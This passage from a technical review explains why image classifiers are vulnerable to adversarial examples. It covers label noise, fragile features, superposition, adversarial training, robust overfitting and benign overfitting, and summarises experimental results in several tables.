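Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that something similar holds for every network with one hidden layer. If the layer has k neurons, they expect any exact fit to have adversarial risk above a constant once the training set's size reaches some polynomial in k and d, divided by q. The covering theorem can require a number of examples that grows exponentially with d. The required size in the conjecture must depend on k because Bubeck and Sellke showed that a model with enough weights can fit noisy labels smoothly. Hao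 and Zhang's kernel theorem gives some support for the conjecture in very wide two-layer networks, though under narrower conditions. Paleka and Sanyal also cite a similar result by Dohmatob for a large class of networks, on data where even the Bayes classifier makes mistakes.

### Vulnerable networks without wrong labels

Networks can be completely vulnerable even when their training labels are nearly all correct. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined a standard network that classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but none when an attacker may change each pixel value by 8/255. Sanyal and colleagues likewise conclude that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust.

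Even networks with random weights, which have not been trained on any labels, can be vulnerable to small input changes. A linear function w · x with random weights shows why. In d dimensions, a random w is almost perpendicular to any given x, so the output is typically only about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. A step of length s along w changes the output by s‖w‖, so a step of about ‖x‖/√d is enough to reverse its sign. For an image of 3,072 numbers, that is 1.8% of the image's length ‖x‖. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) proved that random ReLU networks of fixed depth are close enough to linear around a typical input for the same scaling to hold, up to a constant that grows with depth. Extremely deep random networks are not vulnerable in this way because they compute an almost constant function. It is not known whether networks stay nearly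 linear during training.

**Fragile patterns.** In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace adversarial examples to patterns that predict the class but that a small change can reverse. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change. Ordinary training encourages a network to use any useful feature, robust or not. To show that fragile features exist, the researchers altered each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. Nearly every new label looks wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these images still classified ordinary test images well. The small alterations must therefore contain patterns that also predict the class in real photographs. The researchers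 also built images that kept mainly the features used by a robust network, and ordinary training on these gave a network some robustness.

These apparently wrong labels differ from label noise because something in the image supports them. A network can fit a randomly flipped label only by learning something specific to that image, since nothing in the image supports the label.

Researchers disagree about how much the fragile patterns explain. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with robust features. Networks trained normally on those images were 2.0% accurate under attack at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are as useful as ordinary ones. If they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from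 them alone. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention adversarial examples that do not exploit such patterns.

Sanyal and colleagues argue that networks tend to learn boundaries that are too simple to stay far from the data. In a version of their example, one class sits at the points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on, and the other at (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4) and so on. A straight line can separate the classes, but it passes about 0.35 from every point. A chessboard of unit squares centred on the points also separates them and keeps its boundary 0.5 away, so a shift of 0.4 can move a point across the line but not out of its square. When Sanyal and colleagues trained three ReLU networks on small clusters of correctly labelled points, the boundaries were much simpler, and much closer to the data, than those of the nearest-neighbour rule.

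*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) shows how strong this preference for simple features can be. It reports tests on data in which a simple feature and more complex ones each determined the class. The networks still ranked the inputs perfectly when the complex features were scrambled, but did no better than guessing when the simple one was. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, defined the bias precisely and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

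**Gradient descent.** A third account concerns the solution that training selects. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies inputs that form well-separated clusters, with every label correct. For example, take 25 tight clusters in 10,000 dimensions, with perpendicular centres at a distance of 100 from the origin, so that any two centres are 141 apart. A network can give each cluster its own neuron, which outputs zero for all the others. An input at a cluster centre must then move about 50 to change the network's answer. A linear classifier that adds up all 25 centres, each with a plus or minus sign for its class, also classifies every cluster correctly. But a move of 20 is enough to change its answer, because a single move can change the contributions of all 25 centres at once.

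Frei, Vardi and colleagues proved that trained two-layer ReLU networks have a similar weakness to the linear classifier. Their theorem applies to networks of any width trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The trained network is accurate, but moving an input by a distance of order √(d/k) can change its answer. There is another network that withstands moves of order √d, as does the nearest-neighbour rule if the clusters are tight. Moving inputs along a single direction, with its sign set by the class, changes the answer for almost every input and on every network that training could reach. This matches the findings that a single change can fool a real network on many images and that attacks often transfer from one network to another.

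*Feature Averaging* (2024) describes the same weakness in individual neurons: after training, each hidden neuron's weights are an average of several cluster centres. It reports that more detailed supervision can help. Sanyal and colleagues found a similar benefit on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes belong to broader groups. A network that learned the 100 classes and then summed its outputs within each group was more robust, at every attack size, than one that learned only the groups.

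### Why random noise misses the errors

High-dimensional geometry explains why such weaknesses stay hidden in ordinary tests. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to separate pairs of classes and compared changes chosen to fool the network with random ones. They found a small change that fooled the network, then tried 2,000 random changes up to 2, 5 or 10 times as large. The table gives medians across the pairs of classes for test images. The last three rows include only images for which a chosen change could fool the network, and show for how many of these at least one random change also fooled it.

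| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 95.8% | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| Images open to a chosen change | 90% | 53% | 77% |
| Fooled by random changes, up to 2 times as long | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Up to 5 times as long | 2.6% | 13% | 5.1% |
| Up to 10 times as long | 41% | 57% | 36% |

On ImageNet, changes chosen to fool a pre-trained ResNet-50 succeeded on 94.2% of images, while random changes ten times as large fooled it on only 2.5% of those images.

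Sutton and colleagues explain the gap by considering an input at a distance ε from a flat boundary. An attacker who moves the input straight towards the boundary needs a change of length ε. A random change spreads its length over all d dimensions, so only about 1/√d of it points towards the boundary. In CIFAR-10, where √d is 55, a typical random change would need to be about 55 times as long as the attacker's. The probability that a shorter random change crosses the boundary falls exponentially with d.

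The measured rates are much higher than they would be if the boundary were flat. In that case, 2,000 random changes of up to ten times the length would fool the network on about 0.003% of CIFAR-10 images, but the measured figure was 41%. Either the real boundaries curve around the inputs, or the attack often missed a shorter route to the boundary. Even so, Sutton and colleagues found that training with large random noise hardly reduced the networks' susceptibility to attack and greatly lowered their accuracy.

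Salvatore and colleagues propose that the boundary is so close because the region a network assigns to each class extends in almost every direction. They started from random noise and followed the gradient to find images that the network assigned to each class with more than 90% confidence. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, the images for each class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied in only about 10 by the same measure.

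Inputs tend to lie close to a region with so many dimensions. For two random points in a unit cube, each coordinate adds 1/6 on average to the squared distance between them, or 512 in total for 3,072 coordinates. If a region extends freely along some directions, those directions add nothing to an input's distance from it, because the nearest point in the region can match the input there. In Salvatore and colleagues' simplified model, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a region with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all of them.

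### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. In the networks that withstood attacks better, the class regions had fewer dimensions and lay further from random images. Even in the most robust networks, each region had about 250 dimensions. The measurements of dimension and distance are not independent, because each search starts from noise that varies in every dimension. If a short move is enough to reach the region, the images found will vary in nearly every dimension too. The robust networks had also gone through special training, which could have changed both their robustness and the shape of their class regions.

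Crawford and colleagues asked how many adversarial examples exploit patterns in the data and how many exploit quirks of one trained network. They attacked a network and gave the altered images to four others with the same design and training but different random starting weights. If the four also change their answers, the attack has probably altered a pattern that all the networks use. With small attacks on ordinary networks, a sizeable share of the successful examples fooled only the attacked network. With larger attacks, most also affected the others.

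They then deliberately made adversarial examples that did not transfer, and applied to them the small rotations, crops and colour shifts used in training. About 86% of these examples returned to their original class, compared with under 5% of ordinary adversarial examples. This measure cannot isolate the effect of wrong labels, because networks trained on the same wrong labels may make similar errors around them. An attack that exploits those errors would then look like one that exploits a real pattern.

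*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) examines whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to small input changes. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. Each overlap is small, but an attacker can slightly activate many features whose effects on one target add up. Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. When each feature was active less often, the networks represented more of them and became more vulnerable, apart from a dip where features paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the overlap in these networks, and an indirect measure suggested that it did the same in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly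 in a real network, so the causal evidence comes only from the small models.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, also found that superposition alone is enough to create vulnerability in synthetic settings. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this account to the fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues. It reports that adversarial training removes fragile features from a network, so fewer features remain and they overlap less. The removed features are also those that overlapped most with others.

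The small models of Gorton and Lewis have no class labels, so wrong labels cannot cause their vulnerability. Neither Crawford and colleagues nor Salvatore and colleagues varied the label noise, so their tests support other causes but do not measure how much wrong labels add to the vulnerability. The earlier comparisons across noise rates are still the best evidence of that effect.

### Which networks fit every label

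Image classifiers that pass over a modest training set many times are well documented to fit it exactly or almost exactly. Sanyal and colleagues examined an ordinary ResNet-50 that reached 99.98% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, fitting all but about ten of the 50,000 images. Ordinary training also fitted every mislabelled image they had identified. An ordinary convolutional network reached 100% training accuracy on MNIST with random labels for 15% of the images.

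Some newer models have no such labels to fit. CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, learns to match pictures with captions instead of assigning them to a fixed set of classes. It is still vulnerable to small input changes. Salvatore and colleagues found that the images it matches strongly to a phrase vary in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, even when the phrase is gibberish. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether the largest models of 2026 fit all their training labels, so it is uncertain how far the flipped-label experiments apply to them.

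## Training against attacks, and stopping before the noise is fitted

In ordinary training, a network has to give each training input its recorded label. In adversarial training, it has to give that label to every point within r of the input. Training looks for the weights that minimise

Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ r of ℓ( f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ )

where ℓ is the loss and δᵢ is the change to training input i. This is a min-max problem. An inner search finds the most damaging change to each input, and an outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered inputs. An exact inner search is impractical for deep networks, so most researchers approximate it with about ten steps of projected gradient descent and repeat it as the weights change.

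Wrong labels can make this objective contradictory. Suppose an input wrongly labelled 1 lies less than 2r from an input correctly labelled 0. The balls of radius r around them overlap, and a classifier would have to output both 1 and 0 in the overlap. If the balls around one wrongly labelled input and nine correctly labelled ones share a point, and all ten attacks end there, the loss is lowest when the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.1 at that point, so it predicts class 0. On the line in the first section, with 1,000 examples, 10% of them wrongly labelled, and r = 0.001, about 97% of the wrongly labelled inputs have a correctly labelled one within 2r.

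In photographs the balls rarely overlap. At the usual radius r, even the closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are more than 6r apart, so some classifier can fit them all robustly, though a particular model may be unable to. An attack on a linear classifier can shift its output by r‖w‖, so a robust fit needs an output of the right sign and larger than r‖w‖ in magnitude at every training input. In the earlier example with a million weak features, fitting 1,000 random labels of −1 and 1 takes weights of length 10, so the fit is robust only for r below 0.1. The training inputs are about 4.5 apart, so the balls would not overlap even at 22 times that radius.

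### Which labels stay unfitted

Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images, and an ordinary network fitted them all, as the last section noted. A network trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel failed to fit the labels of 997 training images, 994 of which had been randomised. About 8,100 of the 9,000 randomised labels were wrong, because a random digit is right one time in ten, so the adversarially trained network still fitted almost nine in ten of the wrong labels. It may not have fitted them robustly, since a network can output the wrong label for an image and the correct one for a slightly changed copy.

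Sanyal and colleagues also checked the mislabelled images they had found in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets. They used standard adversarial training and TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on unaltered inputs against stability under attack. Neither method fitted any of the wrong labels.

Adversarial training also fails to fit many correct labels. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The training radius is a straight-line distance.

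| Images | Ordinary training | Training radius 0.25 | Training radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 95.25% | 92.77% | 81.62% |
| Training set | 99.98% | 97.23% | 86.03% |

At a radius of 1.0, the network misclassifies about 7,000 of the 50,000 training images, presumably far more than have wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues attribute part of the lost accuracy to rare examples. An ordinary network memorises an unusual picture of a cat and then recognises similar cats in the test set. An adversarially trained network tends to misclassify both the training picture and the similar test pictures, much as it fails to fit wrong labels.

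To test this, they used memorisation scores much like those in the last section. Training images that only the adversarially trained network misclassified had above-average scores for their class. They also found pairs of nearly identical training and test images that the ordinary network classified correctly but the adversarially trained one misclassified. They picked these pairs by hand, so the pairs illustrate the effect but don't measure its size. In a simulation with classes made of large and small discs, adversarial training did not fit the small discs and kept the boundary well away from the large ones.

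The loss of accuracy from adversarial training varies with the data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Networks trained against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images from CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points less accurate on those from CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, the average gap was 8.5 points. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap was 14.0 points.

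### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks can usually train until they fit all their training data without losing much test accuracy. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that training against attacks for too long makes networks less robust on test images. On CIFAR-10, robust test error, the share of test images that a network misclassifies when an attacker can alter them, fell to 43.2% soon after epoch 100, when the training schedule cut the size of the weight updates. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust error on the training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

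| Data | Radius, maximum norm | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Reducing the size of the updates more gradually did not prevent the rise in robust error, and it raised the lowest error reached. Wider networks had lower robust error but still got worse late in training. TRADES had a reported error of 43.4%, which had looked like a clear advance, but its error went from 44.1% to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end. Standard adversarial training reached 42.3% with the same architecture at its best checkpoint, so much of the apparent progress had come from when researchers stopped training.

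The timing resembles that of ordinary training on noisy labels, where the network fits the wrong labels last. But these experiments used CIFAR-10's original labels, and probably too few of those are wrong to explain a rise of eight points.

### Old labels on altered images

Adversarial training may create label noise of its own. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, point out that an altered image keeps the label of the original, even though the alteration may have made the class less certain. Suppose an attack alters 1,000 images that were certain to be cats, reducing the true probability of "cat" to 0.9 for each. If new labels were drawn from these probabilities, about 100 would be something else, but the training set still labels all 1,000 as cats. Dong and colleagues count this as 10% label noise.

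Unlike a flipped label, each of these labels is still the most probable one, so the theorems about wrong labels do not apply directly. But where the evidence is mixed, a network that fits these labels still has to predict the right class with more confidence than the evidence supports.

Dong and colleagues proved a lower bound on this noise, in an idealised case where the attack follows the true probabilities. If Q is the average true probability of the recorded labels on the original images, the noise is at least

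(r/2)(1 − Q)(a/L) − (r²/4)b

minus a small sampling error. L is the slope of the true probability, and a and b are its smallest and largest curvature within the attacker's reach. For small r, the bound grows with the radius and with the ambiguity of the data. If every original label is certain, Q is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

Their experiments fit this account. They altered 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, by up to 16/255, kept the old labels, and ran ordinary training on the fixed set. Test error rose late in training. This did not happen with the unaltered images or with random noise of up to 80/255, even though the noise made the task about as hard. In adversarial training, the late rise disappeared at small radii and on images that a group of networks classified with high confidence. When a large network trained for more than 1,000 epochs, its robust error eventually fell again,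 as happens in ordinary training with many wrong labels.

The fixed-set experiment shows that the altered images can cause overfitting even without a repeated inner search. It does not establish that the true class probabilities changed, because nobody can observe those for a photograph. An attack also adds fragile patterns that networks associate with other classes. These patterns conflict with the label the image keeps, even if a person sees no difference.

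### Correct labels that a network cannot explain

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace robust overfitting to particular training images. They trained 60 networks for each of four designs, using six robust training methods and ten random starts, and saved each network when its robust test accuracy peaked. They then listed the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 networks of a given design misclassified. There were 8,979 for MobileNet-V2 (a small design), 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the largest design. Most of the images that the small networks all misclassified cannot simply have wrong labels, since larger networks learn them. Mislabelled images may be among the remaining 1,559.

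Lee and Chung's theory explains how such images could do harm. Each input in their model consists of one patch that carries the class signal and several patches of random noise. Most training examples carry a signal that the network can learn, but a few carry a different signal, which they assume the network's weights cannot respond to. Once the network has learned the first signal, the ordinary examples hardly affect its weights. The loss on the others is still high, and the network can reduce it only by memorising their noise patches. Lee and Chung proved that an attacker can then fool the network on at least about half of new inputs, even those with the signal it has learned. A handful of unlearnable examples is enough to cause this, and without them the robust error goes to zero.

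To test this on photographs, one experiment replaced up to 20% of the learnable images in a CIFAR-10 training set with unlearnable ones. The more images it replaced, the further robust accuracy fell late in training. This is better evidence of a cause than timing alone, because the experiment changed the examples and kept the training method. Correctly labelled images that a network cannot learn seem to do much the same harm as wrongly labelled ones.

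### What the remedies achieve

Early stopping means using the version of the network that performed best during training. To choose that version without using the test set, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and stopped a ResNet-18 when its robust error on them was lowest. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the point in training where test error was lowest. Other common remedies did worse when training ran to the end, with errors of 48.8% for cutout, which hides part of each image, 49.1% for mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and 55.2% for a penalty on large weights. The only clear improvement over early stopping alone came from combining it with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which reduced the error to 40.2%.

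A second approach softens the labels. Dong and colleagues trained one network adversarially, then trained another on a mixture of the first network's predicted probabilities and the recorded labels. They chose the mixture and the sharpness of the probabilities automatically, using separate images. All rows below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with r = 8/255.

| Method | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack |
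|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels, trained to the end | 41.4% | 84.9% |
| Recorded labels, stopped at the best point | 47.4% | 82.7% |
| Softened labels with fixed settings, trained to the end | 46.3% | 85.5% |
| Softened labels with tuned settings, trained to the end | 48.8% | 84.5% |

Stopping early recovers 5.9 points of robust accuracy but lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 2.2 points, because that accuracy is still rising when robust accuracy peaks. Tuned soft labels raise robust accuracy by 7.4 points and lower accuracy on unaltered images by only 0.4. On CIFAR-100, they reduced the fall in robust accuracy late in training from 5.0 points to 0.1. These gains come from labels tailored to each image, so they may not carry over to plain label smoothing, which makes every label less certain by the same amount.

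Lee and Chung found that softening labels matters most on the images a network cannot learn. They used five methods to train student networks on the predictions of two robust "teacher" networks. Between its peak and the end of training, the students' robust accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points with a teacher that was confident about the unlearnable images, and by 0.5 points with one that was unsure about them. Final accuracy under a strong set of attacks averaged 40.7% with the confident teacher and 50.6% with the unsure one. The two teachers also differed in design and training data, but the same relationship held across a wider collection of teachers. More robust teachers tended to produce less robust students.

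The evidence on data cleaning is weaker. Dong and colleagues reduced robust overfitting by keeping only images that networks found easy, and Lee and Chung's replacement experiment is consistent with this. Both studies selected images by difficulty and did not correct labels, so neither measures how much cleaning wrong labels would help. Selecting by difficulty also discards rare, correctly labelled images, which ordinary accuracy depends on.

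All of these gains are small compared with the remaining gap. In an April 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, the top CIFAR-10 network classified 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it on an additional 300 million synthetic images for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The next entry scored 75.28% against the leaderboard's standard attacks but 73.10% against one adapted to its design. The 98 robust networks that Bunzel examined in this category averaged 53.4% under attack.

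### When a robust classifier fits the noise

Exact fitting and robustness can coexist. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved this for adversarially trained linear classifiers, in work published in 2023. Labels are −1 or 1 with equal probability, and each input is

x = yμ + ξ

where y is the correct label, μ points from the midpoint between the classes to the centre of class 1, and ξ is random noise with independent coordinates. A small fraction q of the recorded labels is wrong. For straight-line attacks, the main assumptions, up to constants, are as follows.

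| Quantity | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Dimensions d | at least n² log n |
| Class separation ‖μ‖ | above d^(1/4), but at most √(d/n) |
| Noise rate q | below a small constant |
| Attack radius r | at most a constant, and small enough for a robust fit to every training label |

As d grows with n fixed, the classifier fits every label and its adversarial risk approaches q. Chen and colleagues measured this risk against fresh noisy labels, so q is the unavoidable error, and attacks add almost nothing to it when d is large.

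For example, suppose there are 100 training examples in a million dimensions, with a separation of ‖μ‖ = 60 and noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. Suppose also that the weights are the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its recorded label, which is the direction of the first step of gradient descent from zero. If ten labels are wrong, this sum contains 80μ, with length 4,800, plus accumulated noise of length 10,000. Because the sum includes each training input's own noise, even the mislabelled inputs are on the side of the boundary that their recorded labels require, about 64 away from it. A new input's noise is not in the sum, so the input lands on the correct side, at a distance of about 26 that varies by about 1. The table shows how often an attack succeeds on new inputs.

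| Attack radius r | With no wrong labels | With ten wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 25 | 0% | 17% |
| 28 | 0.2% | 98% |
| 32 | 87% | 100% |

Fitting the noise is harmless when the attack radius is 10. At a radius of 28, the ten wrong labels make nearly every input vulnerable, even though the correct boundary is about 60 away and the attack is only 2.8% of an input's length. The classifier here is robust only if the attack is small enough for the given class separation and amount of noise.

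Chen and colleagues ran simulations with 50 training examples, 10% label noise and attacks of Euclidean length 0.1. Training error was always zero. When ‖μ‖ grew as d^0.3 or d^0.4, the adversarial risk fell steadily towards 10% as d increased. When ‖μ‖ grew only as d^0.2, the risk fell at first and then rose. Attacks in the maximum norm, limited to 0.01, gave the same pattern. For norms close to the maximum norm, however, the theory requires the attack radius to shrink as d grows.

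This example is consistent with the covering theorems, which require enough examples to put a wrong label within reach of many inputs, because its training inputs are about 1,414 apart. It is also consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's law. With inputs scaled to length 1 and outputs of at least 1 on the correct side for each recorded label, the classifier's slope is about 16, above the law's lower bound of √100 = 10. The classifier withstands small attacks because an attack of length 1 shrinks to 0.001 on that scale. Hao and Zhang's regression result applies when the total variance of the weak features is much smaller than n. The example does not meet that condition, since the total variance is a million and n is 100, so fitting the noise takes only small weights.

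The 2026 result for vision transformers avoids the conflict differently, by assuming that every training label is correct. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and use attention to weight each patch. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* studies a simplified version with one attention layer. In each image, one patch carries a signal for the class and the others contain random noise. The label always matches the signal, so theorems about fitting wrong labels do not apply. Earlier sections showed that even the nearest-neighbour rule can be robust when correctly labelled classes are well separated.

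The transformer result also assumes many more dimensions than the square of the number of examples, and a signal strong enough for that number of examples to reveal it. The two signals are perpendicular and have the same length, ‖μ‖. If the attack on each patch is shorter than ‖μ‖ by a logarithmic factor, the attention layer learns to favour the signal. With stronger attacks, up to a constant fraction of ‖μ‖, attention stays nearly uniform and the network acts like a linear model, which needs a stronger signal or more examples. In both cases the robust training loss gets close to zero, and the robust test error is at most

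exp( −C d S² (1 − r/‖μ‖)² )

where S is the length of the signal divided by the typical length of a noise patch, and C is a constant. If the bound is two in a billion without an attack, an attack half as long as the signal raises it to 0.7%.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that some deep networks with many more weights than training examples can also fit the labels exactly and be robust, if the classes are well separated, the data are of good quality and the attack is limited. They constructed these networks directly, so the proof does not show that training would find them.

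Lee and Chung also assume that d is at least of order n², yet in their model memorising a few noise patches ruins robustness. Their attacker can change every coordinate by more than the standard deviation of the noise, which is enough to add a memorised pattern to a new input. In the linear example, by contrast, an attack of length 1 can reproduce only a thousandth of a training input's noise. Ordinary image collections do not meet the condition on d in either model. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so n² is 2.5 billion, but d is only 3,072.
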